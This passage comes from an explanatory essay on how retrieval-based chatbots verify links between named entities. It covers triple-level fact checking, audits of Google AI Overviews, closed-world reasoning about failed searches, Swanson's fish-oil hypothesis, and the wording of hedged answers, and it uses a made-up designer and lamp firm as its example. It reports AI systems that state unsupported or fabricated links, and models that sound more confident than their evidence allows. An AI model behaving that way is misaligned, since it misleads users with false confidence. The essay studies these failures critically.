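5. If no passage supports the triple, search again for the pair under other names and with other verbs, then repeat steps 2 to 4.
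6. Keep the claim if it has support, qualify it if only part of it does, and delete it if none does.

Good evidence supports splitting answers into triples. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, had people label about 11,000 triples from 2,100 answers and compared the labels with automatic verdicts. The checkers scored about ten points higher when judging triples than when judging whole answers, and about five points higher than when judging sentences. But their verdicts matched human judgement less well for answers based on retrieved web documents. The best correlation there was about 0.54, compared with 0.84 for answers written from memory and checked against a Wikipedia paragraph.

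A plain triple has no field for a date. *TriQua* (2026) adds qualifiers to the triple, so "in 2009" becomes a pair such as (year, 2009). The checker can then mark only the year as unsupported instead of accepting or rejecting the whole claim.

Suppose a chatbot's draft answer is "Lena Orvick, who designed the Halden vase, also designed Brimstad's first glass lamps, which came out in 2009." Its search returned an interview with Orvick, a history of Brimstad and the trade-fair programme.

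| Triple | Closest passage | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Lena Orvick, designed, Halden vase) | Interview in which she describes designing it | Supported | Keep |
| (Brimstad Lamps, launched, first glass lamps), year 2009 | History of the firm, which names no designer | Supported | Keep |
| (Lena Orvick, designed, Brimstad's first glass lamps) | Programme that lists both names | Neither supported nor contradicted | Search again |

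The system searches for Brimstad's glass lamps together with "designer", and for Brimstad with Orvick's maiden name. If nothing turns up, it deletes the third claim, which leaves two supported facts but no answer about the link. If the search instead finds an interview in which Orvick says that she designed the lamps without giving a date, the system can keep the link but should still attribute the year to the history of the firm.

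### Where the check fails

A program that looks for both names will miss some paraphrases. A museum catalogue might record that Orvick "spent two summers drawing shades for the lamp works in Drammen". If the lamp works was Brimstad, the passage supports the link without containing "Brimstad" or "designed". *S2G-RAG* (2026) handles part of this problem. When the question uses one name and the passages introduce another, its checker has instructions to list the pair of names as an item to look up. The next search can establish whether they refer to the same entity.

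A passage may also be correct but too general, such as one saying that Orvick worked for "several Norwegian lamp makers". *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested a similar case with multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases. Some pages mentioned only a broad family of diseases when the question required a specific one. Adjusted for how they had answered without a page, three models with seven or eight billion parameters abstained 13.8 points less with these pages than with pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family. About half of the extra answers were wrong.

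To confirm the cause, the researchers edited pages that did contain the answer. Models abstained 17.4 points less often when the researchers replaced the specific disease with its family than when they deleted the sentence. Telling the models to choose "not enough information" when a page gave only a broad category did not solve the problem. A link-level check should therefore compare how specific the claim and the passage are.

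Checking passages one at a time can also reject a valid inference. The interview might say that Orvick designed every lamp in the Fjord series, and a catalogue might say that Fjord was Brimstad's first series of glass lamps. The link follows only from the two together. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) addresses this by scoring each claim against each passage, then using the pattern of scores to judge the whole set. The possible verdicts are supported, refuted and insufficient, and "insufficient" explicitly includes passages that are on topic but lack the relation.

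On a test built from multi-step questions, this method had a macro-F1 score (which gives the three verdicts equal weight) of 0.91, compared with 0.65 for averaging the passage scores and 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge. But a model that read all the passages together reached 0.89. On a separate collection of answers with more natural errors, GPT-4o detected bad answers far better than this method, with an F1 score of 0.74 against 0.33. The first result may therefore be a poor guide to how well the method would work in a live chatbot.

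False sources are a harder problem, because a blog post containing an invented link will pass every step. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and adding four passages without an answer. The study counted only abstention as correct, but instructions to abstain failed. But the altered text is sufficient by the definition in *Sufficient Context*, so the system has to judge the source's reliability instead.

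The check also can't catch a claim it never extracts. If the program misses the triple about Orvick and Brimstad when it splits the draft, the false link stays in the answer.

Developers with access to a model's weights can look for other warning signs. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier words influenced each part of an answer. The fabricated parts depended more on what the model had just written and less on the retrieved text. This method might expose a link the model invented, but a claim copied from a false page would presumably look well grounded.

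### How often live products fail such a check

The largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), ran 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and obtained 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into individual claims and compared 98,020 of them with the full text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% |
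| Supported only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, the study's figure for unsupported claims. In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim had support. The credibility of the cited sites was almost unrelated to whether they supported the claims, so citing more credible sites would probably not solve the problem.

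The verdicts seem reliable, since they matched human labels in 98 of 100 sampled cases. Missing evidence is a bigger problem, because the researchers did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which many overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Even that may be too high, because some pages, most clearly weather forecasts, changed before the researchers saved them.

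Other choices in the audit could make the 11.0% figure too low for links between entities. The program that split the overviews missed about 17% of their facts. The audit also counted a claim as supported if it could be inferred from the pages, even if they didn't state it. For example, it accepted an end time for the 2026 Oscars based on the previous year's time and the ceremony's usual length. That inference is reasonable, but by the same standard, a collaboration inferred from a trade-fair programme could count as supported.

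Oumi, a start-up that builds AI models, found a much higher rate in an analysis for The New York Times. It put the factual questions from SimpleQA to Google. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025 with Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026 with Gemini 3. But only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported by their citations, and 33% of all claims were unsupported.

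Much of the difference between 33% and 11% probably comes from the text each study checked. Xu and colleagues used whole pages, while Oumi used the page's title, its address and the fragments that Google's links highlighted. A claim supported elsewhere on the page could therefore fail Oumi's test. Checking the highlighted fragment has some merit, because readers see it first, but failing the test doesn't establish that the model invented the claim. The questions also differed, since SimpleQA consists of difficult trivia and just over half of the trending queries were about sport.

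Oumi's figures warrant caution for other reasons too. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) describes the sample as 4,326 overviews, but Oumi's claim-level results cover only 1,609 queries. Oumi checked its detector by hand on a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews. It also sells technology for building such detectors. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. TechSpot reports that Google can return different overviews for the same query seconds apart.

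Neither audit focused on undocumented links. SimpleQA questions have known answers, and trending subjects get plenty of coverage. The share of unsupported claims is probably higher when no page contains the answer.

### Unsupported and false are different

Whether the sources support a claim does not determine whether it is true. Oumi's breakdown of 4,876 claims shows how much support and truth can differ.

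| Overview's answer to the question | Claims with support | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63% | 29% |
| Wrong | 4% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of all claims. Almost nine in ten unsupported claims appeared in overviews that answered the question correctly, while about half of the claims in the wrong overviews were supported. The table doesn't show how many claims were false, because Oumi judged only whether each overview answered the question correctly, and both correct and wrong overviews can mix true and false claims.

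In their audit, Xu and colleagues separate claims that a cited page contradicts from claims that no cited page mentions. Contradicted claims are more likely to be false, although the cited page could be wrong instead. An invented link between Orvick and Brimstad would normally fall into the second group, because neither the interview nor the company history would contradict it.

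## What finding no source does and does not show

If a chatbot has searched under other names and verbs and still found no page saying that Orvick designs anything for Brimstad, it can truthfully report that it found no source. Saying that Orvick never worked for the firm is a much stronger claim. A failed search supports that claim only if a search would probably have found a source had she worked there, which is a reasonable assumption for some kinds of link but not for others.

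### Closed and open worlds

In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, printed 1978), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named two ways of treating a statement that a database does not contain. Anything the database neither states nor implies is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption.

A flight timetable is a closed world, meaning that a flight it doesn't list can be assumed not to exist. In Reiter's example, an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, so he concludes that the flight does not connect them. He can conclude this because the airline decides which flights exist and has good reason to list them all.

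The open-world assumption gives odd results for such databases. Reiter imagines a school with four teachers and three students, where the records show that two teachers teach student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, a system that makes the open-world assumption names nobody, because no entry rules anyone out. The expected answer is the other two teachers, but to get it, someone would have to enter all eight teacher-student pairs that don't occur. In most domains, negative facts far outnumber positive ones, so it is easier to leave them out and treat every missing entry as a "no".

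The drawback is that the closed-world assumption, in Reiter's words, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and nobody has that knowledge of the web. An airline publishes its full schedule, but nobody has set out to publish a list of every firm that every designer has worked for.

The closed-world assumption can even contradict a source. Suppose a museum catalogue states that either Orvick or her sister designed Brimstad's first lamps. The catalogue doesn't establish that Orvick designed them, so under the assumption that claim is false. The claim about her sister is false for the same reason, so the system concludes that neither woman designed the lamps. Reiter proved that this problem doesn't arise in a consistent database without either-or statements of this kind.

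*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and Ghosh, 2023) surveys methods that take an intermediate position, treating some parts of a database as complete and the rest as possibly incomplete. If a company register must list every current director of Brimstad and Orvick isn't on the list, a system can conclude that she is not a director, but it can't conclude anything about lamps.

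### How much a failed search should change the estimate

In terms of probability, this is a matter of degree. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the link is real. Let c be the coverage, the chance that a real link would be both documented and found. We assume for now that no source reports a link that isn't real.

A search can then fail in two ways. Either the link is real and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − c), or there is no link, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pc. The probability that the link is real after a failed search is the first as a share of the total:

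P(link is real, given no source) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The table applies this to 1,000 pairs of entities, of which 100 have a real link, so p is 0.10.

| | Coverage 0.95 | Coverage 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Real links that the search finds | 95 | 20 |
| Real links that the search misses | 5 | 80 |
| Pairs with no link | 900 | 900 |
| Failed searches in total | 905 | 980 |
| Share of failed searches where the link is real | 0.6% | 8.2% |

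A marriage between two celebrities has high coverage, because reporters and fans would write about it within days. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the couple are married falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and a chatbot can reasonably assume they are not married.

A private business tie, such as a freelance contract between a designer and a lamp maker, has low coverage, so the same failed search lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%. "Probably not" is still a correct answer, but only because most designers never worked for most firms, and the system could have given that answer without searching. If the user has seen the initials L.O. stamped on a Brimstad lamp, 50% might be a better starting point. A failed search would then leave the probability at 44% with low coverage and about 5% with high coverage.

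The formula matches the two assumptions at the extremes of c. It gives zero when c is 1, as the closed-world assumption does, and leaves p unchanged when c is 0, so the failed search is no evidence.

Coverage (c) is the chance that someone documented the link multiplied by the chance that the search finds the page if it exists. A careless query can therefore make finding no source weaker evidence, even for a celebrity marriage. If reporters almost always document such marriages but the search finds their articles only half the time, c is about 0.5 and the probability falls only to about 5%. Better searching fixes that problem but can't help much with the freelance contract, because if people document only 20% of such contracts, even a perfect search leaves the probability at 8%.

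The assumption about false reports is unrealistic, since they can come from mistakes as well as planted pages. For example, Der Spiegel accidentally published an obituary of the elder George Bush in December 2012, while he was still alive (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013, *The epistemology of absence-based inference*). A system that applies the formula should therefore count a search as failed when it finds no reliable report, even if it finds an unreliable one.

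Estimating c is harder because nobody can look it up. Razniewski and colleagues cover ways to estimate how complete a database is from statistical patterns in it and from text. A developer could also test a chatbot on links known to be real and count how many it finds. But most known links are documented, so this test would measure the quality of the search and reveal little about how many links nobody ever wrote down. To estimate that, the system needs a judgement about the kind of link.

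### "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now"

People make this judgement all the time. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, gave the reasoning its best-known name. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, which sets out Goldberg's account, uses the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim, in effect, as follows:

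1. If Canada had declared war, I would have heard about it by now.
2. I haven't heard about it.
3. So Canada has not declared war.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is as well supported as its first premise. Goldberg gives five conditions that together make such reasoning reliable enough for knowledge, provided the conclusion is true and not just by luck. A chatbot's search can fail any one of these conditions.

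| Condition | What it requires | How a chatbot's search can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Someone is disposed to report on such matters | No publication follows designers' freelance contracts |
| Reliable coverage | That source regularly uncovers and publishes such facts | The trade press reports new lamps but seldom names their designers |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to find out and publish | The event is recent, or the search index is out of date |
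| Silence | No report has turned up | A retrieved page does state the link, but under Orvick's maiden name, and the model overlooks it |
| Receptivity | A report would have reached the person if it existed | The query is poor, or the article is paywalled, in Norwegian or on a site that blocks the crawler |

A human reader usually meets the last condition without trying, since news of a war would reach Victoria through colleagues, her phone and the television. A chatbot depends on a few queries and on whatever pages the search provider can read. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence must also spread beyond the source that first records it. If only a paywalled local paper reported Orvick's contract, the chatbot's failed search is very weak evidence that no contract exists.

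ChatGPT wrongly denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, which shows how receptivity can fail. A system that answers without searching can't come across a new report.

When the conditions do hold, finding no source can justify a firm "no". In May 2025, Facebook posts claimed that Jared Goff, quarterback of the Detroit Lions, had turned down a $270 million offer from Elon Musk at a high-profile public charity event. Lead Stories rated the story a fabrication in *Jared Goff Did NOT Turn Down $270 Million From Elon Musk* (2025) after finding no record of it. Both men are famous and the alleged setting was public, so sports reporters would have covered the refusal at once. Had the posts described a private phone call, the lack of records would have been much weaker evidence.

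In the formula, a failed search is some evidence against the link whenever coverage is above zero, though it may be too little to matter. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong as a general rule. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when coverage is good enough, lacking evidence that would justify believing a claim is itself evidence that justifies believing the opposite.

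This reasoning is dangerous because it feels the same when its first premise is false. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* contrasts Victoria with Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. A co-worker says that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim dismisses this because he thinks he would have read about it in the Detroit Free Press. In the example, the claim is true, but the newspaper does not reliably report such stops. Goldberg writes in the Illinois Times about a friend who made a similar mistake. The friend did not believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it.

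A chatbot is especially at risk of making Jim's mistake when both names are familiar, because it can take many pages about each one for good coverage of the link between them. Magazines that would report Orvick's marriage might never mention who was paid to draw a lamp.

Some sources are also silent on purpose. In 2018, the SEC, which regulates US financial markets, replied to a request for records about a named person. It had found nothing in its consumer complaint systems and concluded that it had no such records, though it offered to search again if the requester supplied more information. That conclusion is a reasonable inference about files the agency itself keeps. For investigations, however, the SEC would neither confirm nor deny that any records existed. If an agency always gives that reply, the reply is no evidence either way, and neither is the silence of a company that never discusses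 its freelancers.

### The case for stating a link that nobody has published

Forbidding a chatbot to suggest any link that no source states would prevent many fabrications, but it would also rule out some useful ideas. In 1986, for example, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was the first to publish the idea that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose blood flow in the cold.

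Swanson found it by combining two separate literatures, as *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for biomedical discovery, recounts. A few articles on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. Other articles, whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Simplified to triples, the chain was:

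(Raynaud's patients, have, raised blood viscosity)

(Dietary fish oil, lowers, blood viscosity)

This inference has the same structure as the false chain from Orvick through Halden Glassworks to Brimstad, but its steps fit together better. If viscous blood contributes to the attacks, a food that thins it might reduce them. The contribution of viscous blood was still a guess, because raised viscosity could accompany the condition without causing it. Swanson had sources for both halves of the argument, and so had a reason to expect that fish oil would help, but his conclusion was a hypothesis because no published observation showed that it did.

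A trial soon provided one. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports on 32 patients who took either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. Researchers cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long an attack took to begin. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks.

The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, not in the secondary form, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. In the primary group, 5 of 11 patients on fish oil no longer had an attack in the test at six or twelve weeks, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but an exact test on those counts gives about 0.16, so chance alone could easily produce it. The researchers had also chosen fish oil partly for its effect on blood vessels.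 The trial therefore gives some support to Swanson's conclusion for one group of patients, but doesn't establish that viscosity was the reason.

This success does not show that most such chains are worth stating. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly connected with Raynaud's and ranked the results by the number of shared connections. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and magnesium, which Swanson later linked to migraine, ranked 166th on the migraine list. A more elaborate ranking put both even lower. Some of the candidates above them may also have been good ideas, but a chatbot working down the Raynaud's list and presenting every chain as a finding would have made more than a thousand other claims before it reached fish oil.

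A question about two named entities makes this worse. Researchers distinguish open discovery, which starts from one subject and looks for anything that might be connected with it, from closed discovery, which starts from two subjects and looks for something that connects them. "How is Orvick connected to Brimstad?" is a request for closed discovery. Two well-documented names nearly always have some shared connection, such as a supplier, a trade fair or a mutual acquaintance, so finding one is weak evidence of a direct link.

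Doctors could test Swanson's hypothesis on new patients, but no experiment can establish whether Orvick drew a particular lamp in 2009. That would take a document or someone who was there, and if neither turns up, the question may never be settled. Meanwhile, a conjecture can harm the people it names, as the Munich publishers found when an overview merged them with another firm. A developer could therefore reasonably let a chatbot propose untested links between a food and a disease, clearly marked as hypotheses, but forbid it to speculate that a named company is involved in fraud.

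## What the answer should tell the user

When a chatbot finds no source linking two entities, the best reply depends on what the search returned. "I don't know" is honest, but it omits whatever the search did find and leaves the user unable to tell whether the link is false, unrecorded or just missing from the results.

### Six kinds of answer

| Answer | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The system couldn't search, or anything it added would mislead | "I can't search the web right now, so I can't answer this." |
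| Partial answer | Good sources cover both entities, but none states the link | "I found no source saying that Orvick designed lamps for Brimstad. The firm's first glass lamps came out in 2009." |
| Correction | A source contradicts the link, or would almost certainly have reported it | "Orvick said in an interview that she has never worked for a lamp maker." |
| Clarifying question | A name fits two entities, and the answer depends on which one the user means | "Do you mean the glassware designer or the electrician?" |
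| Report of a weak source | Only an unreliable page states the link | "One collector's blog makes this claim but gives no source for it." |
| Labelled inference | Documented facts make the link plausible without establishing it | "Halden Glassworks supplied Brimstad, so her designs may have reached its lamps, but that is my guess." |

For an undocumented link, the partial answer is usually best. It describes only the search, so it is correct whether or not the link is real. A correction needs more evidence because it is a claim about the link itself. A chatbot should correct someone who asks why Ukraine bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, because reporters established that Russia had shelled the monastery. A failed search for a freelance contract doesn't justify a correction, since such contracts often go unrecorded.

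A partial answer can mislead if the question contains an accusation. Suppose a user asks whether a publisher is part of a scam, and the chatbot replies that it found no connection but then describes another firm's scam at length. Even if every sentence is accurate, the reader could come away associating the publisher with fraud, so a short answer is safer.

Clarifying questions take up the user's time. Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, models should weigh this delay against the risk of acting on incomplete information (OpenAI, 2025). Often a chatbot can state its assumption instead of asking ("Assuming you mean the glassware designer...") and let the user correct it.

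When only an unreliable page makes the claim, the chatbot has to decide whether to mention it. There is a good case for mentioning it if the user has probably seen the page or soon will, because silence would leave the claim unanswered. But each mention spreads the claim, so a chatbot should be reluctant to volunteer a serious accusation against a private person. If it does mention the page, it should name the publisher and say why the page is unreliable, because "some sources suggest" could mean one anonymous blog or several independent newspapers.

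When an answer includes an inference, it should label the specific step that the system inferred. In "Orvick, who designed for Brimstad's supplier, probably designed its lamps too", a citation at the end would support only the claim about the supplier, but a reader could easily think it also supports the claim about the lamps.

### A bad answer and a better one

Suppose a user asks, "Which lamps did Lena Orvick design for Brimstad?" The search returns an interview with her, a history of the firm and the trade-fair programme that lists both names. A bad answer might read:

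> Lena Orvick appears to have designed Brimstad's first glass lamps, released in 2009. The collection reflects her lifelong interest in coloured glass and marked a turning point for the company. AI can make mistakes, so please verify important information.

A better answer would be:

> I found no source saying that Lena Orvick designed lamps for Brimstad. I searched under her married and maiden names. The company's history dates its first glass lamps to 2009 but doesn't name their designer. A trade-fair programme lists both Orvick and Brimstad as exhibitors but doesn't indicate that they worked together. Brimstad may be able to tell you who designed the lamps.

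The first sentence now answers the question. The user assumed that Orvick had worked for Brimstad, and a reader who stops after that sentence will still learn that the assumption has no source. The answer doesn't call the assumption false, because the search hasn't shown that it is.

The revised answer drops "appears to have" because the phrase suggests that some evidence points to Orvick, when none does. Such a hedge can make a fabrication more believable because it looks like careful judgement.

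The year stays, but it now dates the launch of the lamps, which the company's history documents. The sentence about coloured glass is gone because it depended on the false link. Orvick may well have mentioned coloured glass in the interview, but that has nothing to do with Brimstad's lamps. The "turning point" is also gone because it had no source.

The answer should mention the programme because a user who keeps searching will probably find it and might read too much into it. For a less specific question, such as "How is Orvick connected to Brimstad?", the fair would be the main documented fact.

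Two specific sentences replace the general warning. In one, the chatbot lists the searches it made and the names it used, so that a user who knows another spelling can suggest it. The list must include only searches the chatbot actually made. In the other, the chatbot suggests who might know, without claiming that Brimstad kept records, since that would be another guess.

For a voice assistant, the first two sentences would be enough.

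### What hedges do to readers

A hedge is useful if it makes people doubt wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to an AI system's turns in a joint task. In one condition, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct answers to hedge all 36 wrong turns and none of the right ones. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the right ones hardly changed (from 79% to 74%).

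A real system has no labels marking which of its answers are wrong. In another condition, the system hedged whenever its measure of uncertainty was high, and 69% of the answers it hedged were wrong.

| Turns in the self-hedging condition | Accepted without these hedges | Accepted with them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, but not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, but hedged | 87% | 49% |

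None of these differences was statistically significant, so the table is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, misplaced hedges hurt more than well-placed ones helped. The rise in the second row could then be because people who see hedges on some answers trust the others more.

Wording also affects how much users rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This is a modest reason to prefer "I found no source" to "no source is available". The first version is also more accurate, because the search may have missed a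 source.

Another problem with vague hedges is that people use them for more than one purpose. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that speakers also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to protect themselves in case they are wrong. Readers may assume a chatbot has similar motives. They could then read "She may have designed the lamps" as politeness, whereas "the company's history doesn't name the designer" has only one reading and is easy to check.

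General warnings seem to change attitudes more than decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared five conditions for health answers from language models, with and without risk warnings. The warnings lowered trust on every scale the researchers used. But people's confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers stayed fairly high in all five conditions and did not differ significantly between those who had seen a warning and those who hadn't. People who saw warnings may still have made better decisions, since the study's confidence ratings don't measure accuracy. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a standing notice helps people decide which particular answer to question.

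### Marking the doubtful link

A system that checks each link in a draft could mark the doubtful one instead of hedging the whole answer. In a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for single tokens, for relations and for the whole answer.

Uncertainty marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. Marks on relations and on whole answers made people less confident in their own final answers. Marks on relations also led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. These people reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty marks, but did not agree with it more often.

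That is a drawback for link-level checking, because users may rely on the marks instead of checking claims themselves. If the checker misses a fabricated link, the unmarked claim could look safer than it would if no claims were marked. Telling the user where to look next, as the better answer about Orvick does, might counteract this, but that would need a separate test.

Pew Research Center's data on Google's AI summaries showed that few people check sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews research on language models more broadly and concludes that users rarely verify answers systematically. They also tend to trust answers with references, even when the references are irrelevant or invented.

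According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments found that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when the support is weak. The bad answer about Orvick could link to her interview and the company's history, and both sources would look reliable. Most readers won't open them, so the chatbot has to say in the answer itself that neither page mentions the connection.

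### Google's warning notices

Search engines have also had to tell users when results are poor. Google introduced a notice in 2020 for searches without a good match, another in 2021 for results that are changing quickly, and a third in 2022 for results of doubtful quality. In the third, Google told users that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic".

In all three rounds of their audit, nearly all the notices Robertson and colleagues found were of the first kind. The notice about fast-changing results appeared twice in each of the first two rounds and ten times in the third. Its rarity is unsurprising, because the researchers ran old queries long after the events that had prompted them.

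The low-quality notice was rare and unstable. Of the 301 queries that carried it in October 2023, 154 had lost it by March 2024, while 74 other queries had gained it. In June 2024, the researchers ran the same 301 queries 73 times, about four hours apart. The notice appeared every time for 40 queries, sometimes for 90 and never for 166, and the other five returned no results. Some of the variation came from changes in the results, but the researchers found no rule that explained all of it.

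The notice also never appeared on a search restricted to one website, even when that site had the lowest possible quality score. Someone could share a link to such a search and send people to unreliable pages without a warning.

In the first round, Google put the notice on only 0.45% of the results pages that scored poorly on a simple measure based on the average quality of the sites listed. Most pages with the notice did not score poorly, so Google's system evidently used a different standard for low quality. Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google discontinued the notice around August 2024.

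Even the notice for poor matches might not appear for a search about Orvick and Brimstad. It was more common on long queries, so it would be more likely to appear for a full question. But it was less common when Google estimated that it had many results, as it would for two well-known names.

AI answers don't seem to have an equivalent banner. The standard notice that AI can make mistakes is the same whether the search returned ten good sources or none. No published audit appears to have checked whether any chatbot shows a notice that depends on the quality of its results, and Robertson and colleagues list search engines built on language models as a subject for future work. A chatbot can put the warning in the first sentence of its answer, so it doesn't need a banner.

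### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's guidance now covers undocumented links fairly directly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A question about Orvick's lamps for Brimstad has an unsupported premise, and nobody knows whether it is also false.

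In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

The October 2025 edition was more specific on two relevant points. It counted deliberately withholding information as lying by omission if the information would materially change the user's understanding. A chatbot comes close to this when its search finds nothing and its answer leaves that out, although "deliberately" is hard to apply to a model. The edition also required that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question. OpenAI's models don't always meet this requirement. In the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, GPT-5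 Mini rejected fewer false claims when the user demanded a report confirming them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude's behavior, published in January 2026, sets much the same standard under the heading of calibration. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also describes needless warnings and caveats as a failure to help.

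OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differ more in approach than in what they ask for here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as centred on character and virtue. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases. For undocumented links, a hard case would be a damaging rumour that appears on only one blog. A full answer would spread the rumour, but a refusal would leave the user with only the blog to read.

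These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests that OpenAI built to measure the difference. In October, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models tended to give decisive answers rather than express uncertainty. In one, from 2023, the models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, from 2025, models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe, which is when users need those explanations most.

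### Do caveats make a chatbot useless?

Users complain about caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing user feedback. Such feedback is good evidence that caveats annoy users but weaker evidence that they are unnecessary, because users who don't check an answer can't tell whether its caveat was justified.

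The stronger argument against caveats is that many would be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the index and that a chatbot adds a warning whenever a checker objects to the search results. If the checker catches 61% of the failed searches but also objects to 28% of the other results, as one did in the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, the chatbot would warn on 61 of the 100 and on 252 of the other 900. About four in five warnings would then appear on questions that the index could answer, and users would have good reason to start ignoring them. (Some of those 252 might still be justified, because the search may have missed a page that was in the index.)

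A false alarm does less harm if the system reports what it found than if it refuses to answer, because a refusal withholds both the facts and their source. A user who reads "the company's history doesn't name the designer" still learns when the lamps came out, and can open the history if the statement seems wrong.

Robertson and colleagues cite research suggesting that search warnings generally help people judge low-quality or biased results, but that a notice about a source's unknown reputation may slightly lower trust in accurate sources. Such a notice could lead readers to doubt a small newspaper that accurately reported Orvick's work for Brimstad. It would be fairer for the chatbot to say that a single local paper reported the link, and to quote the sentence.

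The complaint is therefore mostly right about standing disclaimers and strings of "may" and "perhaps", which appear on good and bad answers alike. It is much less convincing against one sentence that names the missing fact and appears only when a search has failed. Without that sentence, the answer about Orvick would be a list of facts about glass and lamps, and the user would probably conclude that she had designed them.
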